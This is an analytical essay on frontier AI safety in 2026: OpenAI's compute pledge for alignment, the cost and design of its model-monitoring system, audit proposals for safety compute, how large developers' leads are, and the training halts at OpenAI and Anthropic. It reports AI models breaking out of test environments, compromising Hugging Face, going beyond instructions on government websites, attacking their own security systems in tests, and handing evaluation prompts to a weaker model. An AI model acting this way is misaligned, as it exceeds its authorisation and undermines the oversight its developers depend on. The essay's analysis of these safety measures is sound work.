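The critics have the better argument. If the team received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, it got between a fifth and two thirds of what it was due at 5 percent a year, depending on whether the 1 to 2 percent refers to the 2023 stock or the growing total. At 20 percent a year, it got at most about a sixth. OpenAI's conduct fits the promise only if most of the compute was due at the end, and nobody who wanted to solve the problem within four years would have chosen that schedule. Other teams at OpenAI may have used a great deal of compute on superintelligence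 alignment, but the company has published no accounts that would show it.

There is also a case for OpenAI's decision to have safety researchers work within the wider research organisation instead of keeping them apart. Holmes considers it in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics have good reason to be sceptical. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that they wanted rigorous testing tightly linked to the development of each model. Safety researchers who work this way may have more influence on the models the company builds, but it is much harder to tell how much compute they use.

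### What monitoring costs

In August 2026 OpenAI published another figure of 20 percent. This time it was the cost of monitoring its own models during research, which the company estimated at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). (Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to its training.)

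The monitoring starts with small detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the rest of the session. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

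OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its newer Astra model, it monitors every use that involves tools.

The figure is a fifth of the compute used for monitored inference, not of all the company's compute. If monitored inference took a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take 5 percent, and if it took a tenth, monitoring would take 2 percent. OpenAI has not published the share that it monitors, and it says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

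Even so, 20 percent is a considerable safety tax. Leike thought a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, although customers don't notice a tax on internal research in the same way. OpenAI accepted the 20 percent tax, along with delays to its research, after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. A company can evidently find compute for safety when it considers the danger immediate.

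This monitoring still isn't a substitute for the research budget that OpenAI promised in 2023. Monitoring is a cost of running models that the company wants to run anyway, and it rises and falls with their use. As long as the company treats it as a condition of running them, nobody has to argue for it each quarter. A safety research budget has no such protection, because capability research can continue without it. The results may also be years away, and a company can always postpone the funding to the next quarter.

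Monitoring can catch a model that tries to steal data this week. Researchers can also learn something from it about how models misbehave, but it doesn't give them a method for aligning a model too capable for people or weaker AI systems to supervise. If OpenAI stopped running its models, its monitoring costs would fall to zero, but researchers would still need to find that method.

Restricting a dangerous model doesn't automatically shift compute to safety either. After OpenAI tightened the rules for using Astra on August 7, the compute used by Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning workloads fell by 59 percent in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), other models took up about 85 percent of the difference, and total compute in those workloads fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that discussions about pacing should also cover how companies use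 the compute that restrictions free.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI has not published the share of its compute that goes to safety research. *Research acceleration* covers agent use, experiments and the effects of restrictions in some detail, but does not give that share. Google DeepMind appears not to have published its share either.

Anthropic has gone furthest, releasing three measurements in September 2026 that it hopes other companies will adopt: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The compute figures compare AI development with safety research for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)).

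A large training run that begins or ends in the week measured could change the split considerably, and one week's figures can't show whether safety compute is keeping up as the company grows. If compute spending quadruples every year, as You estimates for Anthropic, a company could double its safety compute every year and safety's share would still halve each year.

Anthropic also warned against treating the share as a measure of its total effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher may spend weeks designing an experiment that runs in an afternoon on a few chips, and a company that doubled the number of such researchers would hardly change its safety share. But the Superalignment team's experience shows that some safety work needs a lot of compute, so a low share could mean either that the researchers needed little or that they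 asked for more and didn't get it.

Measurements of oversight are more detailed. In August 2026 Anthropic's real-time monitors blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions by its agents, IT之家 reported. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a person. These figures help in judging the monitoring, but they don't include how much compute it uses.

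Outsiders can't easily work out from company finances what share of spending goes to safety. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest. It has no separate category for safety, and researchers would need the companies' internal records to add one.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment staff's. They would monitor figures like these and report incidents. Until they or other outside evaluators publish results, the public has only the companies' own statements about how much compute goes to safety.

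### A commitment that outsiders could check

Promises to spend compute on safety should be relatively easy to check, because chips are expensive physical objects and companies already keep records of who uses them. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a statement quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. It is harder to decide which work counts as safety.

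Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen make the most detailed proposal for reporting how AI companies use their compute in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each company would log every job it runs, with the chips, the hours, the person responsible and, for research, the code and data. It would convert different chips to a common unit, estimate how many were idle, and sort the jobs by whether they advance capability. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

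An invented company illustrates what a disclosure might look like. The company uses 64 percent of its compute for research that advances capability, 4 percent for research that doesn't, and another 4 percent for classifiers that detect misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. It could report a safety share of 4 percent, or 8 percent if it counted the classifiers. If it also relabelled less than a fifth of its capability research as safety research, it could report 20 percent without changing how it uses its compute.

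Dean and Larsen would prevent this by counting any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Most of the work on InstructGPT would then probably count as capability research, although OpenAI did it to align the model. The rule gives developers no credit for some useful safety work, but without it a company could decide for itself how much of a mixed project to call safety.

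The auditor would also need a way to catch mislabelled projects. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies describe perhaps 30 of the projects they classify as not advancing capability, chosen at random with odds proportional to each project's compute. If 10 percent of the compute in this category actually went to capability work, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be about 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description, and a company could try to hide work on chips outside the log.

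They think additional measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be good enough to verify a large slowdown, such as a cut in capability research from 66 to 20 percent of compute. But if the error is a share of total compute, it is larger than the 4 percent that the invented company uses for research that doesn't advance capability, so small safety shares may be hard to verify even with a good audit.

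The table compares OpenAI's pledge with terms that an auditor could check.

| Question | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | Checkable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Which total? | Compute "secured to date" | All compute used in the period, in a stated unit |
| When? | Over four years | A minimum for each quarter, with no postponement |
| What counts? | Superintelligence alignment, later "AI safety" | A published definition, with a rule for mixed work |
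| Does monitoring count? | Not stated | Reported separately from research |
| Who gets it? | One main team and many others | Named teams, or a fund whose managers the company names |
| Who gives it up? | Not stated | Customers, capability research or both |
| Who checks? | Nobody | An outside auditor with access to the logs |
| What if the company misses the target? | Not stated | A stated remedy and legal liability for false reports |

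The same amount of safety compute can affect the pace of AI development differently depending on who gives it up. Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that taking compute from a company's capability research slows that research, while taking it from customers does not.

To make companies liable for false disclosures, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The disclosures would later move to financial reports or be regulated directly, so that false figures would have serious consequences. Dean and Larsen expect this to improve companies' internal checks too, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not signing something untrue.

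A minimum share has another weakness, which follows from Anthropic's point about effort. If safety researchers can't use all of their compute well, the company may fill the quota with large experiments of little value. The company could instead reserve a fixed share of its chips for safety researchers, let other teams use those chips when they are idle, and publish how many requests from safety researchers it refused and why. If Fortune's sources are right, such a report would have revealed the Superalignment team's problem within a quarter or two.

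## How large is the leading developer's lead?

By late 2026, no company had a lead that outsiders could measure with confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level. Google, xAI and Meta were about five to eight months behind them in August, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. These figures cover only publicly available models, but a developer's slack depends on all the models it and its rivals have, including unreleased ones.

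Release dates are the simplest measure of a lead, but they mostly show when companies chose to release their models. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic was two days ahead. Other measures include benchmark comparisons, chip counts, and estimates of how long a rival would need to copy what the leader has.

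### What is a five-point gap worth?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), which is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

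Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, five points are a little over four months of progress.

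That lead lasted eight days at most. By 17 November, when Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in eight days, so it must have mostly built the new model by the time Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The four-month figure came from comparing Anthropic's newest model with an OpenAI model that was already two months old.

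The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either way. If the two November scores had independent errors of that size, the gap was 5 points, give or take 4.5, which means a lead of anywhere from two weeks to eight months. The models take many of the same tests, so their errors probably partly cancel and the range may be narrower.

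In November Epoch AI began estimating how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. So even before Fable 5.2 came out, there was more than a one in four chance that Astra, OpenAI's best public model, was not the leader.

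Converting points to months is also uncertain, because the pace of improvement changes. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year, which would make a five-point lead equal to ten months. Between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, it rose by about 11.5 points in five months, which would make the same lead just over two months. The faster pace is based on only two models, and Epoch AI changed its scoring method between them, though the change moved recent scores by only about a point on average. Fable 5.2's score was at the upper edge of the 90 percent range that the earlier trend predicted for mid-November, roughly 164 to 174.

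Who leads also depends on the task. Astra's first published score was 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1, and Astra set a record in mathematics. But in software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Software engineering is probably more informative than mathematics for a company that wants to know how fast its rival can build the next model.

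The same pattern appeared in November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. By Hong's account, it averaged 17 points less than Fable 5.2 on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

A lead can even disappear without any change to the models. In many comparisons in September, Fable 5.1 beat Astra 66 to 61 on another independent index. Le Recul found that those scores came from an outdated version of the index and that both models scored 53 on the current one.

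### Models that outsiders can't test

The larger problem is that developers have stronger models than the ones they release. Axios reported that by 9 September 2026, less than a week after releasing Astra, OpenAI had revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Two months later, the index still listed Astra as OpenAI's best model.

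If the leader uses each model internally for *a* months before release and its rival does so for *b* months, the real lead is the public lead plus *a* − *b*. Suppose one company waits six weeks before release, roughly the minimum for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the other waits four months. The public lead is then wrong by two and a half months, and outsiders don't know in which direction.

Some capability also stays hidden after release. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several testing organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, a version of Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Fable 5 refused some of the test prompts and passed others to an older, weaker model. Its index score may therefore understate what Anthropic's researchers could do with Mythos 5.

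A developer deciding whether its lead is large enough to pause knows its own unreleased models but has to guess what its rivals have. Governments have the same difficulty with foreign developers. The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies get better at collecting and analysing information about foreign AI development.

### How far behind are the other developers?

The table uses each company's best score in Epoch AI's data up to mid-August 2026, when the record was 162.5. The third column counts the months from the first release of any model that scored at least as high to the release of the company's own model. The last column counts from the date when the trend line for the best models reached that score.

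| Developer and model | Score | Months behind the first model to match it | Months behind the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 | 6 |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 | 8 |
| Moonshot (China), Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 | 5 |
| Alibaba (China), Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (China), V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 | 8 |

The methods give different results because companies release models every few weeks or months, while the trend line rises smoothly. For this reason, scaling01 prefers to compare fitted lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Meta's result shows how much the choice of method can matter. Muse Spark 1.2 scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which puts Meta six months behind. But it scored only a tenth of a point above GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released two months before GPT-5.3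 Codex, so a slightly lower score would have put Meta eight months behind.

Google's position has probably improved since August. The table lists a Flash model, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, and the company has since released Gemini 4 Neon. Kan and colleagues call Neon an impressive improvement, though still overrated.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months on Epoch AI's index, with an average of seven months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's top model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March. These findings are compatible, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. On Epoch AI's index, 2.7 percent of a score of 160 is 4.3 points, which takes nearly four months to gain at the usual pace.

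Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it, so these models are available even to developers with no frontier research of their own. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 they were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures can differ because the lag in months is how long ago a closed model was as good as the open one, while the gap in points is the distance to today's best model, which may have jumped ahead since.

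yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from June. The open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 was nine points ahead of it on the index he used.

Open models are further behind in some areas that matter for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI safety institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

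Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

### Catching up with a developer that has stopped

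A rival that is six months behind and advances at the leader's pace stays six months behind while both keep going. Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. If the leader stops, the time the rival needs to catch up depends on how fast it can advance once the leader is no longer advancing.

If a developer with a lead of *L* months pauses and its rival continues at a fraction *v* of its earlier pace, the rival catches up after *L*/*v* months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind now and would take about a year to catch up if American frontier development halted. These figures imply that China would advance at only a third to two thirds of its earlier pace without new American work to learn from.

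The one-year estimate is an untested judgement, and it depends on what the leader stops. If American companies stopped training but began selling their best unreleased models, Chinese developers could keep learning from those models for months. If China has been relying less on American work than the AI Futures Project thinks, *v* is closer to 1 and the estimate shrinks towards the ordinary lead.

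The one-year lead would also be available only if every American frontier developer halted. If Anthropic alone had stopped on 9 November, the relevant rival would have been OpenAI, which drew level within eight days.

Gan uses the one-year estimate as a limit on delay at every level of capability. A developer that falls 15 months behind its original schedule breaks the limit even if it later makes up the time, because a rival could have overtaken it in the meantime.

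The American lead looks much larger when measured in chips than in benchmarks. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. New capacity worldwide grows about 2.5 times a year. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would take a little over two years to reach America's present level.

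That is nearly four times the seven-month average on the index. American capacity is split among many companies, and much of it serves customers, while Chinese developers can rent chips abroad. They also save compute by learning from work that others have already done. Chip counts are therefore a better measure of how fast a country could advance alone than of how far behind it is now.

### What shrinks a lead

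Theft is the fastest way for a rival to catch up. A trained model is stored as files of numbers called weights, and a rival that steals them has the leader's capability as soon as it can run them. The rival still needs chips and skilled staff to build a successor, so a single theft may help it only for a while, but repeated thefts would keep it close to the leader.

A rival can also copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is cheaper than finding the methods independently. It requires access to the model, however, so withholding the model protects against distillation, though not against theft. Distillation also becomes less useful as the rival catches up, because there is less left to copy.

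Developers struggle to prevent this without obstructing legitimate users. According to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, Anthropic planned a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that would have secretly weakened the model for researchers who used it to develop competing AI, then dropped the idea. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes a letter in which technology companies urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful extraction of a model.

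Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on Chinese competitors, but it is still true that every month of lead preserved through better security is a month the leader could use for safety work.

Security is less effective at keeping in the ideas that researchers carry in their heads. Researchers who change employers take with them their knowledge of which experiments failed, which may save a rival more time than knowing which succeeded. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's closest competitor.

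Companies have also published important results that rivals could use. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter pointed out that Google published the transformer, the design that OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on. Another commenter thought that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a rival with few chips can read about a new method long before it can benefit fully from it.

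### What could widen a lead

More compute widens a lead when the rival can't copy the leader's advances. In Gan's 18-month scenario, compute doubles every six months and research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. A rival that started level with the leader but had a quarter of the chips would work at half the leader's speed at any given capability and date. It would finish after about 27 months instead of 18, so the difference in chips alone would give the leader a lead of almost nine months.

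Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, can shorten the leader's lead. Under Gan's assumptions, a rival that has as many chips as the leader but reaches automated software engineering six months later finishes only about two and a half months behind. Compute keeps growing in the meantime, so the rival can run each stage of research with more chips than the leader had at that stage.

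The lead shrinks from six months to two and a half, but the gap in capability becomes almost five times as large. The leader is ahead by about a tenth of the range when the rival reaches the starting point, and by about half of it when the leader finishes.

A developer with a short lead would have little time for safety work before its rival caught up. In the meantime, though, its systems might be so much more capable that the rival could not compete with them, if they did what their developers intended. How much room this leaves for safety work depends on whether the company can use the gap in capability to protect its position.

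### The leads that plans need

Plan C, in which the leading company slows down to work on misalignment, needs a lead of two to nine months. In mid-November 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a measurable lead over the other, so neither could count on even two months. If they had slowed down together, they would have needed that lead over Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers. By the August figures, those rivals were two to nine months behind, although Google may have come closer since.

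Plan B needs an American lead of one to three years over China. The measured lead is shorter, and only the estimate for a complete halt reaches one year.

This uncertainty makes even a real lead harder to use. On 9 November, Anthropic could have measured its lead at a little over four months. If it had wanted to pause for three months, the chance that its lead was really long enough would have been about 70 percent, given errors of the size calculated above and before allowing for unreleased models. OpenAI had an unreleased model at the time, as Anthropic would have discovered within eight days.

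## Do developers halt when warning signs appear?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work for safety reasons, with each halt lasting between two weeks and about two months. Neither company stopped all its work on more capable models, and each decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, so its halts that year were voluntary.

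### What Anthropic promised

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, relied on conditional commitments, or promises to act if a stated condition is met. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

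In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious list of safeguards for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps part of the old promise, a duty to delay, in an appendix about competitors. The duty depends on who else is close to a "highly capable" model and how careful they are.

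| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
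| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Any other situation | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

The last row includes the case where Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. In that case, competition makes stopping hardest and Anthropic has no duty to delay.

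Even the commitment in the first row requires less than it seems to. Anthropic does not define a "significant" lead. Suppose it is clearly five months ahead and considers anything under three months insignificant. If it stopped completely while its rival kept going at the same pace, the commitment would expire after two months.

Clear evidence about competitors is also hard to get. For example, Anthropic's lead in November was measured at about four months but disappeared within eight days. A company that waits for clear evidence that it is ahead will rarely have to act on this commitment.

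Both commitments to delay also apply only when models are very good at AI research. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition does not cover cases where AI help only keeps overall progress from slowing down. A model that broke into outside computer systems would not trigger either commitment unless it also met one of these conditions.

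If Anthropic has no lead, its main obligation is to explain itself. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but continues partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway, it must also publish a comparison with those rivals and set out the benefits of continuing. In that case, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its mission. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision.

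### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In a post introducing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge by then, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

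Ambiguous evidence is a problem for any plan that relies on stopping at a warning sign. Anthropic responded to its own uncertainty by introducing stricter safeguards, but it found that ambiguous evidence did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND considers the highest of its security levels for AI models "currently not possible" and expects that developers will need help from national security agencies to reach it. A developer that promised to reach that level before training a more capable model could have to stop for years.

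Anthropic argues more broadly that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

It is fair to call the change a broken promise. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the levels that would have made it hard to keep. By its own account, it had met the earlier requirements without undue burden.

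Anthropic says in its defence that it always described the policy as a living document. It could have formally kept the promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than making it meaningless, but it still leaves rivals and the public with little reason to rely on the next one.

In an earlier example, from May 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its third level of safeguards in the same month that it first activated that level. It explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users rather than theft by a few employees. This may well be right, but Anthropic changed the requirement at about the time it had to meet it.

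Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and added that it might pause even when the appendix does not require it to.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety rules that depended on what their rivals did before Anthropic did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

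Such clauses make each company's caution depend partly on the others', so one careless developer can give all of them a reason to relax. The rules may have changed since then. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### OpenAI's first halt

Two events led OpenAI to halt some of its work in the summer of 2026. In July, the company disclosed that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In early August, tests of Astra, a model still in development, showed large advances in its cyber abilities.

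OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its framework. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident, so a written threshold led to a halt before the model had caused any known harm.

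OpenAI stopped several activities for different lengths of time:

- Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure option fairly quickly.
- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.
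- From 7 August, it paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Many of these were still paused on 18 August.

eWeek reported in *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that product work, most deployment and most research continued. OpenAI's own compute figures support this, since other models took up most of the compute that its restrictions on Astra freed.

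OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify the cost. The restrictions also interrupted safety research, because researchers need to run a model to study it. OpenAI shortened that interruption by moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

Altman told Heath (2026) that "various degrees of misalignment" were behind the hold on the largest run. The run was therefore on hold partly because of the models' behavior and partly because of weak security around them. This is close to the situation most safety plans describe, in which a developer finds signs of misalignment and stops to investigate.

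### The basis for restarting

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. If the hold began right after the July incident, it lasted four to eight weeks, depending on the exact date of the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days after the restart, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

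The case for release rested largely on comparisons with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

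These are large improvements. But OpenAI designed the second test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can pass such a test and still fail in a new way. The company had learned this a few weeks earlier, when its long-running research model failed in ways that existing tests had missed.

The results also provide little evidence about the large run, which was meant to produce future versions of Astra. OpenAI wrote that it had restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but it did not say it had found the cause of the misalignment or that the problem was gone. A developer can reasonably continue with a model it doesn't fully trust if it can contain the model, which is the purpose of control measures. But requiring containment is a lower standard than waiting until the misalignment is solved.

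Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the evaluation group METR worked with OpenAI and that two independent testing organisations published their own analyses. These outside groups reviewed the incident, but OpenAI described the decision to resume as its own.

### OpenAI's second halt

On Friday 25 September, four weeks after restarting the run, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it paused again, halting training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

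Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports a further trigger, which was that one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet in September. The government website incidents dated from the summer, so they may have happened before OpenAI tightened its security, but this one happened after the restart, so the August safeguards were evidently not enough.

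On 28 September OpenAI also held back the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which can make it more useful but also more likely to do things nobody authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

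On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The halt had lasted at most four weeks. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training.

Like the restrictions on Astra in August, this halt covered internal use as well as training. The limit on internal use matters because OpenAI's researchers use the newest models to help build the next ones.

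### Anthropic's halts

In July, Anthropic disclosed three of its own incidents from that summer, in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some work too. It had stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for unreleased models "for several weeks". It also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own.

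The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic could have meant that its models' growing capabilities did not require a general pause, even while it repaired particular training environments. But the public heard about the pause only after most of the work had resumed. Other developers may have paused without announcing it, or seen warning signs and continued, and outsiders would not know.

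By 1 September Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring. The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams had stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, so the length of the stop depended partly on how quickly teams met them.

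Anthropic's next halt came without a preceding incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and protection against theft than it had at the time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

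*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the models to safety projects. The delay applied only to pretraining and did not affect Anthropic's existing models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Anthropic could therefore keep improving the models it had already pretrained.

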